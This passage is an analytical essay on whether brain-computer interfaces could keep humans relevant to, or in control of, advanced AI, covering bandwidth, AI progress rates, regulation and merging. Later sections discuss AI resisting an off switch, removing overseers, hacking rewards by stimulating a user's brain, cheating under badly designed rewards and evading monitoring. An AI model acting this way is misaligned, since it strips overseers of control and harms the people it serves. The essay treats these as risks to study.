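Suppose an AI drafts a 200-word reply for her from a few brain signals. Typing it at 60 words a minute would have taken 200 seconds. Reading the draft at 250 words a minute takes 48 seconds, so she finishes about four times sooner. This helps her, but a faster implant would not shorten her reading time, and an ordinary email program can write drafts without electrodes. She could approve the reply without reading it, but then the AI would be deciding what she says.

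Unconfirmed signals can still be informative. An implant might detect surprise or dislike before the person has put it into words, which is roughly the continuous feedback that McConaghy wants an AI to learn from. This feedback could well exceed ten bits per second. But a doctor also learns a lot from a patient's pulse, and we don't usually say that the patient has told the doctor anything. How much influence such signals give a person depends on who receives them and what the recipient wants, since they would also be useful to an advertiser.

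### Whether thoughts run faster than speech

All the measurements behind the ten-bit estimate come from behaviour, so they can't show how fast unexpressed thoughts run. Even the cube example counts only what Cherry later used to solve it. Jiang accepts that there could be a faster inner stream of plans or meanings, and calls its size an empirical question. The lack of data on this stream is the most important gap in Zheng and Meister's case, because Musk thinks an implant would release it.

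Many people feel that they think much faster than they can talk. Zheng and Meister call this the Musk illusion and compare it to an illusion about sight. A whole page of text seems sharp, but someone who fixes their eyes on one letter can make out only a few letters on either side. The page seems sharp because they can look anywhere on it. Similarly, someone who could think any of a thousand things in the next second may feel as if they were thinking all of them. This is a plausible explanation for the feeling, but it doesn't prove the feeling wrong.

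Jiang offers an evolutionary reason to doubt that the inner stream is very fast. Some mammals have brains thousands of times larger than others, yet their main brain rhythms have similar frequencies. One speculative explanation is that muscles work at similar speeds in all mammals, and a brain has to match the speed of the body it controls. Thoughts that ran a thousand times faster than any movement would have been little use to an animal. The argument is suggestive at best, since people can do things, such as algebra, that had no obvious evolutionary use.

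An experiment could test for a faster stream more directly if decoders of inner speech were much better than they are today. A participant would silently make up a story as fast as she could while an implant recorded her brain activity and software turned it into text. The story would have to be her own, because if the researchers supplied it, they might only be measuring what went into her brain, as with the tones that Paradromics played to sheep. They would also have to subtract whatever a language model could have predicted from the story so far, because otherwise a decoder could score well by predicting most of the text instead of decoding it from her brain activity.

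Afterwards she would go through the text at her own pace and mark the sentences she recognised, with invented ones mixed in to check that she wasn't just agreeing. If she produced 100 bits per second for several minutes and reliably told her own sentences from the invented ones, Zheng and Meister would be wrong about thought. At five bits a word, that rate is 1,200 words a minute. If the rate stayed near 13 bits per second as the implant went from 1,000 electrodes to 10,000, a hidden stream would look much less likely, though its defenders could still say that the electrodes were in the wrong place.

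Existing experiments may also be too simple to show everything the brain can do. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister says that researchers usually have people or animals repeat one task over and over. A driver, by contrast, switches between the road, the mirrors and the speedometer every few moments, and needs different information from each. Meister suggests that this switching might be what all the neurons are for, and would like researchers to study it.

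Comparing typing with dictation can test, without surgery, whether slow output holds people back. If it does, someone who types at 60 words a minute and dictates at 160 should be able to write a report more than twice as fast by dictating it. If they spend most of their time working out what to write, dictation will help far less.

### Getting knowledge in

To keep up with AI, people would also have to take in more information, but the case for an implant is even weaker here because healthy eyes already deliver far more than anyone can absorb. A student can read every symbol on a page of unfamiliar mathematics in two minutes and still need the rest of the afternoon to understand it.

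According to the reading-group guide *SRG 4*, Bostrom considers brain-computer interfaces an unlikely route to superintelligence, partly because of the health risks. In his 2014 book, he adds that extra data would do little to speed up thinking unless the parts of the brain that interpret it also improved. Those parts make up most of the brain, so an implant that improved them would have to do nearly everything a brain does. Anyone who could build such an implant would already have human-level AI, which would work just as well outside the body.

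Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that screens already send the internet into people's brains. An implant would be an improvement only if it delivered knowledge in a form the brain could use without reading and understanding. They write that scientists are still a long way from decoding the "data format" of thoughts and beliefs.

Brains may not share a single format for storing knowledge. A computer can open a file from another computer because programmers agreed in advance on how to store the contents, but each brain develops its own way of storing what it learns. Xie and Alanwar describe research that found between 5 and 13 measurably different concepts of common things, such as penguins, among 100 people. Most of them assumed everybody else had the same concept. To upload a fact about penguins, a device would have to fit it to the recipient's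 idea of a penguin, and to everything else that person believed about birds, ice and zoos. Readers do this conversion for themselves, which is part of why learning is slow.

The obstacle to loading knowledge into a brain is working out how to write it there, not the amount of data. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who absorbed ten bits per second, day and night, for 100 years would acquire a little under four gigabytes. An ordinary home connection of 100 megabits per second could send that in about five minutes. The calculation leaves out anything the brain picks up unconsciously, and the brain may need far more space to store the information than the information itself takes up. More electrodes alone won't solve the writing problem, but if someone did solve it, a person might gain years of education in an afternoon. That would be a much better argument for implants than faster typing.

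Physical skills pose a further problem because they depend on the body as well as the brain. Jiang gives the example of copying a pianist's pattern of brain activity to another person. The pattern would have to suit the recipient's hands, muscles, sense of touch and habits of correcting mistakes. A command that moves a large hand to the right key would leave a smaller hand short of it. Jiang thinks stimulation might make practice more efficient, for instance by giving better feedback, but sees no way to skip it. Jiang leaves open whether a device could write facts and abstract ideas directly to the brain. That question matters more for keeping up with AI than whether a device could transfer piano skills.

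### How much time a faster link would save

Suppose a person spends ten minutes of an hour-long task communicating with a computer and the other fifty thinking. An infinitely fast link would cut the task to fifty minutes, making the person 1.2 times as fast.

In general, if communicating takes up a share *p* of the time and the link becomes *s* times faster, the whole task becomes

1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

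times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out whether speeding up one part of a program is worth the trouble. In the example, *p* is one-sixth. A link ten times faster makes the person about 1.18 times faster, so nearly all of the possible benefit comes from the first tenfold improvement. Going from ten times to a million times faster adds almost nothing.

For some work the benefit would be smaller still. Typing an 80,000-word novel at 60 words a minute takes about 22 hours. If the author spends 1,000 hours on the book, an infinitely fast link would save about 2% of that time.

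A faster link helps most when communicating takes up nearly all the time a task requires. Someone who can only spell out words with their eyes, at five words a minute, needs 20 minutes for a 100-word message. At 60 words a minute, they would need less than two. A faster link also helps with continuous control. A person guiding a robotic arm has to adjust its direction, speed and grip together, and would find it frustrating to do this with spoken commands. Jiang most wants better implants for these uses.

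The best argument for Musk's view is that AI will shorten every part of a task except the communication. Suppose a task takes fifty minutes of thinking and ten of communicating, and an AI can do the thinking in one minute. The task then takes eleven minutes, and an infinitely fast link would cut it to one, making it eleven times faster. The better AI gets, the larger the share of the remaining time a person spends communicating, which is what Musk predicts.

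But the person doesn't spend all of those ten minutes sending words. If they spend two minutes typing and eight working out what to ask for and making sense of the replies, an infinitely fast link saves only the two. The task takes nine minutes instead of eleven, again about 1.2 times faster. Zheng and Meister's evidence suggests that this case is closer to the truth, at least for people who can speak or type normally.

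Zheng and Meister expect machines to move ahead of people in any case. Developers already have to limit AI players in tournaments of the strategy game *StarCraft* to a rate of action that humans can manage. Today's roads suit drivers who think at ten bits per second, but once the last human driver retires, engineers could rebuild them for machines that think at thousands of bits per second. Zheng and Meister advise people to keep off the roads at that point, because they would be too slow for them.

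In the eleven-minute task, the person makes all their decisions during the eight minutes that no link can remove. A company that wanted the task done faster could still cut those minutes by not consulting the person.

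## Whether interfaces could arrive in time

Even an interface that did everything its advocates hope for couldn't preserve human influence that had already been lost. Premise 6 is that interfaces will arrive before that happens. To judge this, we have to compare how fast AI and implants are progressing, and allow for trials, regulators and the time people would need to get used to the idea of elective brain surgery.

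### Two rates of growth

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete. Its researchers time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which they call the model's time horizon. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. By November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

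The nearest equivalent for implants is the number of neurons that researchers can record at once. In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that this number had doubled every 7.4 years for five decades, according to *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024). *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (2021) reports that the trend held for the next ten years. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) gives shorter doubling times of 5.2 years for electrodes and 1.6 years for optical imaging, in which a microscope picks up light from neurons that glow when active.

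Something that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(60/*d*) in five years.

| Quantity | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Length of task AI completes half the time | 3.6 months | About 100,000-fold |
| Neurons recorded by imaging | 1.6 years | 8.7-fold |
| Neurons recorded by electrodes, newer estimate | 5.2 years | 1.9-fold |
| Neurons recorded by electrodes, 2011 estimate | 7.4 years | 1.6-fold |

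These rates measure different things, and none of them is a forecast. Doubling a model's time horizon or an implant's electrode count doesn't double what the model or the implant's user can do. If METR's rate held for five years, models would complete tasks that take a person about 1,400 working years, and it is hard to say what such a task would be.

The faster rate for imaging doesn't help implants much yet. The neurons usually have to make a fluorescent protein, which researchers genetically engineer laboratory animals to do, and the microscopes see only about a millimetre into living brain. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* predicts that electrode recordings of 10,000 neurons should be commonplace by 2035. At 5.2 years per doubling, reaching all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would then take another 120 years. A useful implant wouldn't need nearly that many, but nobody knows how many it would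 need.

A company can also progress faster than the trend. In 2025 Neuralink presented a plan to increase the number of electrodes in each implant from 1,024 in 2024 to more than 25,000 by 2028, which would mean doubling it roughly once a year.

Counting people with implants gives a very different result. Neuralink had three participants at the end of 2024 and 21 by 28 January 2026, according to Tesla Mag, so the number doubled about every 4.6 months, nearly as fast as METR's time horizon. At that rate, 10 million people would have the implant by 2033. I put no weight on that date, because growth from three volunteers to 21 is very little evidence of how a product would sell.

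### How far to trust the AI figures

The 3.6-month figure probably overstates progress on ordinary work. Some of METR's newer tests call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

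Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests like METR's favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to grade them. He points to data from inside OpenAI and Google showing that AI there can handle only much shorter tasks. He also finds that the task length at which OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than the best-known forecasts implied.

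Naam seems to be right that METR's figures are too high for real research. OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, so their time horizon on research was a few hours at most, while METR's figure was up to 27 hours. But OpenAI's numbers also show rapid growth. The agents did better on these tasks in October than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could do with a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. Part of that increase may come from researchers handing over different tasks. Doubling every seven months would mean 380-fold growth in five years. The gap between AI's growth and that of electrodes is so large that it remains even after correcting for Naam's objection.

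AI progress might also speed up. METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that its models were improving on well-specified tests roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Outsiders can't check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

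Forecasts have since moved closer. In October 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). His co-founder Shane Legg uses "Minimal AGI" for an AI that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can. On 25 November he put the chance of it before 2028 at more than 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, as Digg reports in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

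Both men were forecasting something short of superintelligence, but others expect superintelligence soon too. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of an AI that could fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* scenario, now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The magazine adds that even in the AI safety community, most people expect the extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months.

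### From trials to healthy users

No health authority had approved a Neuralink device by 30 October 2026, according to Tesla Mag. The company was running trials in the United States, Canada, the United Arab Emirates and Britain, and reported no serious side effects. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists two active studies, on controlling devices and on speech, with a vision trial still to come. Across all companies and universities, the number of people who have ever had an implant for communication or movement is probably in the low hundreds at most.

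In the United States, a company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can test a risky implant in people. It normally begins with a feasibility study, which tests the device in a few patients to help establish whether it is safe and worth developing. A larger pivotal trial then has to show that the device works. The company can apply to sell the device only after that trial, and the FDA reviews the manufacturing as well as the trial results. The agency can give a promising device priority, as it has for Neuralink's vision implant, but this doesn't lower the standard of evidence.

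Earlier brain devices took ten years or more to go from first surgery to US approval. In 1987, surgeons first used modern deep brain stimulation, which treats tremor with a permanently implanted electrode, and the FDA approved it in 1997. The first cochlear implant operation was in 1961, and the first US approval was in 1984. Neuralink first implanted its device in a person in 2024, so if it took as long as deep brain stimulation did, its approval would come in 2034.

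China has been quicker. In March 2026 its regulator approved NEO, an implant from the Shanghai company Neuracle for people whose hands are paralysed after a spinal injury in the neck. The first patient had received one less than two and a half years earlier, in October 2023. NEO has eight electrodes, which rest outside the membrane around the brain, and it operates an air-powered glove that closes the user's hand. So approval can take less than a decade, at least for a simple device that doesn't penetrate brain tissue. The implants that are supposed to help people keep up with AI are more complex and do penetrate it.

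Approval for healthy users would be a further step, because regulators weigh a device's risks against its benefits to the intended user. For someone who can't move their arms, regaining the use of a computer may easily justify a small risk of bleeding or infection. A healthy person would take the same risk for a device that, so far, controls a computer about as well as a mouse does. Doctors in the United States may use an approved device for purposes the FDA hasn't reviewed, so a few healthy people could get implants early, but companies couldn't advertise them for that use.

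People accept elective surgery when it is safe enough. Hundreds of thousands of Americans a year have laser eye surgery when they could wear glasses. Surgical capacity might not be a great obstacle either. A robot that assisted with four operations a day, 250 days a year, would assist with 1,000 a year. Implanting 1% of American adults, about 2.7 million people, would take 540 robots five years, which a large company could probably manage.

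The harder problem may be that early buyers would get a poor product. Ashlee Vance writes in LIFE Magazine's *The Merge* that Noland Arbaugh went into his operation knowing that his would be the worst implant Neuralink ever made. He had good reasons to go ahead anyway, but a healthy person could wait for the next version, particularly if replacing an implant meant more surgery. If many people waited, they would slow the technology's progress.

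### Musk's timetable

Musk has been giving dates for Neuralink since 2017, and enough of them have passed to see how he does.

| Date of forecast | What Musk expected or hoped for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | A product for severe brain injuries in about four years | Nothing on sale by October 2026 |
| 2017 | Implants for healthy people in eight to ten years | Only patients in trials so far, with the last year still to run |
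| July 2019 | A first human patient by the end of 2020 | January 2024 |
| December 2021 | First patients in 2022 | January 2024 |
| November 2022 | A first patient in about six months | 14 months |
| August 2024 | Ten patients by the end of the year | Three |

Musk's predictions were too early every time. In 2019 he allowed about 17 months for the first operation, and it took 54. In late 2022, when the company had finished nearly all the preparation, the operation was still more than twice as far off as he said. Regulators caused some of the delay. Reuters reported in 2023 that the FDA had turned down Neuralink's first request for a human trial, partly out of concern that the threads might move inside the brain. That concern was reasonable, since some of Arbaugh's threads later pulled out of his brain tissue.

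Some of Musk's forecasts aren't due yet. In 2024 he suggested that millions of people might have a Neuralink within ten years if all went well. Multiplying that time by the same factor of two or three gives a date between 2044 and 2054. This correction is crude, because a company may get better at forecasting with experience.

Musk's latest deadline is about to expire. On 31 December 2025 he wrote that Neuralink would start high-volume production in 2026 and make surgery almost entirely automated, according to *Elon Musk* in Becker's Hospital Review. He also said the threads would go through the brain's outer membrane without surgeons having to remove it, and a team in Toronto did this in May. But no regulator has approved the device, so Neuralink could supply it only to people in trials, however many it made.

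He has predicted what the implant would do much more accurately than when it would do it. Several participants can now control a cursor about as well as someone using a mouse, which plenty of people doubted in 2017. But the dates matter more for premise 6.

### Cyborg horses

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that augmented humans will never catch up with AI, however well Neuralink does. They imagine someone in 1908, the year of the Model T Ford, trying to keep horses competitive by adding machinery to them. A cyborg horse as fast as a racing car may be possible in principle, but engineers would build the racing car first, even if work on the horse had begun up to twenty years before the first mass-market car.

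The reasoning behind the joke is that building something from scratch is easier than improving something that already exists and has to stay alive. A car designer who wants more power can fit a bigger engine, but someone improving a horse has to work around its lungs, bones and temper. AI developers have the car designer's freedom, whereas an implant has to suit a brain that nobody designed and that has to keep working.

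I find this comparison persuasive about keeping up with AI, but less so about keeping control of it. People rode horses for thousands of years without being able to run as fast. A rider needs to know where the horse is going and be able to stop it, and an interface that let people do the same with AI could be valuable long before they could match its abilities. But a rider already understands what a horse is doing, and an interface would have to provide that understanding of AI. Musk's argument is about keeping up, so the comparison still counts against it.

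Yudkowsky and Soares also worry that research on interfaces could help AI development. If neuroscientists began to work out how brains store knowledge, AI researchers might apply that partial understanding before anyone had finished the implant. This is possible, but the effect may be small. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that spending $100 million on brain emulation, a related field, would bring advanced AI forward by about a day.

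Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless favour making people smarter. They think smarter humans could never compete with a superintelligence but might help humanity find a way out of its situation. This is a much less demanding goal than having people in general keep up with AI, which would require millions of them to have implants that improved as fast as AI did. A few hundred researchers might be enough, if they became clever enough to solve problems that nobody has solved so far. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't think even this would work in time unless AI research stopped, and they call augmentation "no substitute" for a halt.

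### Embryos and emulations

The main alternatives to implants for raising human ability look slower. One is embryo selection, which means creating several embryos by IVF and implanting the one whose genes predict the highest intelligence. Current methods would add perhaps two or three IQ points. A child from an embryo chosen in 2027 would turn 25 in 2053. If the forecasts are even roughly right, whether AI makes humans obsolete will have been settled long before then.

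Whole brain emulation means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer. The copy could think faster than a person and wouldn't need an interface. The most advanced simulation of a whole organism so far is of a tiny worm, and the simulated worm can crawl but not learn. Muir (2026) reports in *How far are we from a human brain simulation* that researchers at the Allen Institute, a neuroscience centre in Seattle, expect to emulate a small animal within several years and a human perhaps within our lifetime.

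Mapping even a mouse brain would be slow and expensive. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that photographing all its neurons and their connections would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Having people correct the resulting map would cost another $7–21 billion. AI is rapidly reducing the cost of correction, but the cost of photographing is harder to reduce because someone still has to slice the brain and image it. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger than a mouse's, so photographing one with the same methods would take roughly 240,000 microscope-years.

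### Help from AI itself

One reply is that AI will make neurotechnology progress faster than it has in the past. Software already accounts for much of the recent improvement in implants. A capable enough AI could also design better electrodes, plan experiments and write the regulatory paperwork.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* examines how far this could go for emulation. With superintelligent help, the analysis would take almost no time. But tissue would still have to soak in chemicals for weeks, neurons grown in a dish would need months to mature, and researchers would want to emulate a mouse before destroying a human brain to scan it. The paper estimates that the work would take about six months if everything goes right the first time and someone spends around $10 billion, though over a year is more realistic.

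An implant has to work in a living person, which may take longer. Engineers can speed up some of the testing by soaking devices in hot salt water. By a common rule of thumb, every extra 10 °C doubles the speed of ageing, so a year at 67 °C is equivalent to about eight at body temperature. But they can't use heat in this way to find out sooner how much scar tissue will form around an electrode in a patient. Suppose a new implant needs five years of design and analysis and seven years of surgery, healing and follow-up. If AI made the design and analysis ten times faster, the total would fall from 12 years to 7.5.

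AI also speeds up AI research, probably sooner than it speeds up research on interfaces. Researchers can run an experiment on a model overnight on a computer they already have, but an experiment on an implant requires a surgeon, a patient and an ethics committee's approval. So I expect help from AI to widen the gap between AI and interfaces before narrowing it.

Another reply is that the interface could come after superintelligence. If people build a superintelligence that cares what they want, they can then ask it for an interface, much as Louis XIV got his power back from his regents. The superintelligence might design in a year or two what would take human engineers fifty.

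Good interfaces may well come about this way, but accepting that means giving up premise 6. People would stay relevant because someone had aligned the AI, and the AI would later build the interface for them. If alignment failed, the AI would have no reason to build it. Anyone who expects this outcome should probably fund alignment research rather than interface research.

### Limits on AI

The remaining reply is that AI development could be delayed. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far enough beyond human understanding. News' *OpenAI proposes limits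 on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) quotes them as saying they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

Under the proposal, the limits on AI could rise as safety techniques improve and "as human capabilities grow", according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. If companies kept to this, they would have to hold AI back until human capabilities grew, and premise 6 would almost follow. But a lot depends on what counts as a human capability. A person with a good AI assistant can do far more than one without, and if that counted, every improvement in AI would raise the limits on AI.

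The companies would also need a way to measure the gap. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that a model gave to the *i*th word that actually came next, its perplexity over *n* words is

2^(−(1/*n*) Σ log₂ *p*ᵢ).

A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words each time. A lower perplexity is better. In practice, models predict tokens, and companies divide text into tokens differently, so their models' scores are hard to compare.

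Perplexity also misses a lot because it describes a model after pre-training, the stage in which it learns to predict text, and leaves out the later training that teaches it to reason and use tools. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, made a similar objection on 4 December when he published the equivalent figures for Claude. He compared pre-training loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, with Anthropic's index of what finished models can do. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives these figures for OpenAI's older models:

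| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Kaplan adds that developers could game the measure, and that a limit on pre-training would push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can train a model to cheat. He would rather combine several checks, including capability tests on finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors based at the company, and a delay before a company uses a new model to develop the next one.

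Kaplan is surely right about the measure, but a better one wouldn't solve the problem of enforcement. OpenAI's proposal doesn't settle where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, instead wants a law under which public agencies or licensed testers could block a model, and companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor.

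The delays in both plans are far too short for implants to catch up, and neither plan was designed for that purpose. Anthropic has put off training its next model by at least six weeks. A ten-year delay would take about 40 of Amodei's longest waiting periods. A limit tied to human ability could in theory last as long as necessary, but every company and country with the chips to build a better model would have to respect it the whole time.

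### What would count as early enough

Interfaces would have to arrive before people lose the ability to decide what happens. That loss could come years after AGI, or even superintelligence, because for now people run the power stations and chip factories.

Suppose engineers need four years to develop an implant that improves how healthy people think or make decisions, trials take another five, and five more pass before enough people have one. The whole process would take 14 years and end in late 2040. If AI halved the development time and regulators moved as quickly as China's did with NEO, it would take nine and a half years and end in mid-2036. The later end of Hassabis's forecast for AGI is October 2029. On the optimistic schedule, people would have to keep their influence for more than six years after AGI, delay AGI by that long, or combine the two.

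I trust the four-year figure for development least. It assumes that researchers learn to write something as complicated as an idea into a brain, and nobody knows whether that will take four years or forty. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) calls it currently impossible to understand completely what each neuron is doing at any given time, and even individual regions of a mouse's brain take tremendous effort to characterise.

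The schedule would be much shorter if only a few people needed the implant. A few hundred researchers or officials could get one in trials, without general approval or a mass market. That would remove most of the last five years and some of the trials. This group might then be able to supervise AI for everyone else, who would depend on them much as people now depend on a handful of AI companies.

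## Whether a person merged with AI would still be in charge

Suppose the implant works and arrives in time, and a woman uses it to connect her brain to an AI far more capable than she is. Together they run an investment fund that does extremely well, but she might have contributed nothing to its success.

### Disconnecting the brain

The test for historical irrelevance can also be applied to one person and the AI linked to her brain. If cutting the link while the AI keeps running doesn't change which shares their fund buys and sells, her brain was contributing nothing to those decisions. In that case, merging lets her follow the AI's work and spend the profits, but gives her no influence over what it does.

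This test can mislead in both directions. An AI that has worked with her for ten years may know that she refuses to invest in tobacco, and would keep avoiding tobacco companies during an afternoon without her. The trades would stay the same even though her wishes were shaping them. To detect this influence, one would have to leave the link in place and change what she wants. If she dropped her objection and the fund began buying tobacco shares, she was in charge of at least that decision.

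Now suppose the AI waits for her approval before every trade, and she always gives it. Disconnecting her would stop the fund, yet she directs it about as much as the British monarch directs Parliament. Every bill needs royal assent to become law, but no monarch has refused it since 1708.

She could also do almost none of the thinking and still be in charge. A taxi passenger makes one decision, where to go, while the driver makes hundreds. This works because the passenger understands the possible destinations and the driver is willing to go to the chosen one. In a merged pair, the AI might have options she couldn't understand, as in Conitzer's story about the ants, and it might not be willing to carry out her decisions.

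### Rivals without a human part

Even if she passed the test, her fund would have to compete with others that had no human in them. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the pseudonymous writer niplav expects the AI to hold a merged pair back for as long as it is worse than a person at most of the work. After that, niplav expects the human to hold the pair back, because people think more slowly and the AI has to translate its ideas into concepts they can use. The experiments on human-AI teams found something similar, with teams doing worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the human.

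Even a small handicap could lose merged pairs most of their business in a few years, because investors can move their savings to AI-only funds as soon as they notice the difference in returns. If investors didn't switch, the handicap might not matter for a long time. For example, if the pairs earn 10% a year, AI-only funds earn 12%, and each group starts with half the money and reinvests everything, the pairs still hold about 29% of the total after 50 years.

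Governments could require every fund to have a human part. From 1865, British law required someone to walk ahead of any self-propelled vehicle on the road. Parliament exempted light vehicles in 1896, when motor cars were starting to appear and the rule would have held them to walking pace. Autopilots do most of the flying on airliners, but airliners still carry two pilots, who are useful in emergencies and whose salaries are a small part of the cost of a flight. A rule requiring human involvement seems to last when the people are still useful or cost little. A human who slowed an AI down a thousandfold would be very expensive, and any country that insisted on one would lose business to countries that didn't.

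### The brain as the source of goals

Defenders of merging reply that the brain can supply the goals and leave the thinking to the AI. In Musk's layered model, the clever cortex already works largely for the simpler limbic system, and AI would work for both. Urban, in an essay on Neuralink that niplav quotes, adds that this arrangement would feel natural. He resisted the idea until one night it struck him that "The AI would be me." Nobody says "my limbic system is hungry", and when the AI solved a problem, its user would likewise feel that they had solved it themselves.

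He may be right about the feeling, but people are poor judges of where their choices come from. In a Swedish experiment published in 2005, participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other photo. Participants missed most of the switches, and many explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. A person whose AI made all her decisions might feel just as sure that they were her own.

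The layered model of the brain is badly out of date. Steffen, Hedges and Matheson (2022), in *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune*, explain that all vertebrates share the same basic brain regions in different proportions, and that evolution did not stack a thinking layer on top of an emotional one. Emotional responses involve the cortex as well as the limbic system, and no circuit lies dormant until fear activates it. The hippocampus, which anatomists traditionally count as limbic, is mainly important for memory. Many neuroscientists have stopped using the term "limbic system" because the parts it covers don't do one job.

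When Lex Fridman objected that people also want power and to relieve suffering, Musk said the desire for power is limbic too, but he accepted that there are "higher level goals" such as understanding the universe. If so, the cortex supplies some of the goals as well as the means.

The analogy could still hold despite its bad anatomy, because hunger does direct sophisticated planning. Drives and planning evolved together over hundreds of millions of years, and animals whose planning ignored their hunger starved. Nerve fibres carry the hunger signal, but animals act on it because they evolved to. An AI has no such history with its user's brain, and would respond to her wishes only if its developers had trained it to. Musk's wording allows for this, since he told the Lex Fridman Podcast that AI might try to make the limbic system happy "in a benign scenario". His analogy describes what a benign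 AI would do, but gives no reason to expect the AI to be benign.

An AI connected to a person's brain could use what it learns there to serve someone else's goals. Suppose two tired people who long for a rest have identical implants that transmit this wish perfectly. One implant connects to an AI trained to carry out its user's plans, and the other to an AI that a travel company has trained to maximise sales. The first AI would clear its user's diary, while the second would sell its user a cruise. A faster connection would make both AIs better at what they were trained to do.

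niplav argues that an AI with a goal of its own might also try to get rid of anyone who could overrule it, for the same reason that Russell expects it to resist an off switch. Merging therefore helps only if the AI is already aligned or doesn't pursue a single goal as far as it can. niplav also points out that someone at a keyboard can already do everything an implant would let them do to supervise an AI, only more slowly. If an implant made a supervisor twice as effective, that advantage would disappear once the AI became twice as capable. A tenfold advantage would last a little over three doublings of the AI's capability.

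The better argument for brain-computer interfaces is that developers could use them to train AI. niplav describes several ways. The AI could show a person possible outcomes and read from her brain how much she would like each one. She could follow the AI's reasoning as it happened and catch plans she objected to. Or she could do the long-term planning herself and leave only the short-term steps to the AI. Speed is again a problem for the last two. The first would give developers better data than typed ratings do, but the AI might learn to produce the brain signal instead of the outcome. In the 1950s, researchers put electrodes into rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current by pressing a lever. Some pressed it thousands of times an hour. An AI rewarded for signs of satisfaction in a person's brain could similarly get its reward by stimulating that brain directly, if it were able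 to.

niplav claims no expertise in neuroscience or AI alignment, and came away from the exercise thinking somewhat better of interface research than before, but still considered other work more promising. Musk was once much more confident. In a 2016 interview quoted in *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment*, he said that if anyone who wanted an interface could have one, that would solve the problem of controlling AI, "because we are the AI collectively". The same post observes that it isn't clear what merging means and that the strategy seems quite unpopular among people who work on AI safety. It isn't clear who "we" are, either. Eight billion people with implants would want as many incompatible things as eight billion people without them, and something would still have to settle whose wishes the machines followed.

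### Whether the AI could be part of the person

All of this treats the person and the AI as separate parties, one of which might not obey the other. If the AI were part of her mind, asking whether she controls it might make as little sense as asking whether she controls her memory.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave the best-known argument for this possibility in 1998. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything down in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address in it and goes to the museum too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he already believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up. On this view, a mind can include objects outside the skull if they are always at hand and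 their owner trusts them automatically.

Erler and Müller mention the extended mind as a challenge to the ordinary distinction between tools and enhancements. On the ordinary view, a calculator doesn't improve anyone's arithmetic, because it does the arithmetic for them. But if the calculator counts as part of the user's mind, the user has become better at arithmetic. The case for counting an AI as part of a person would be much stronger than the case for a pocket calculator if the AI answered as quickly and reliably as memory.

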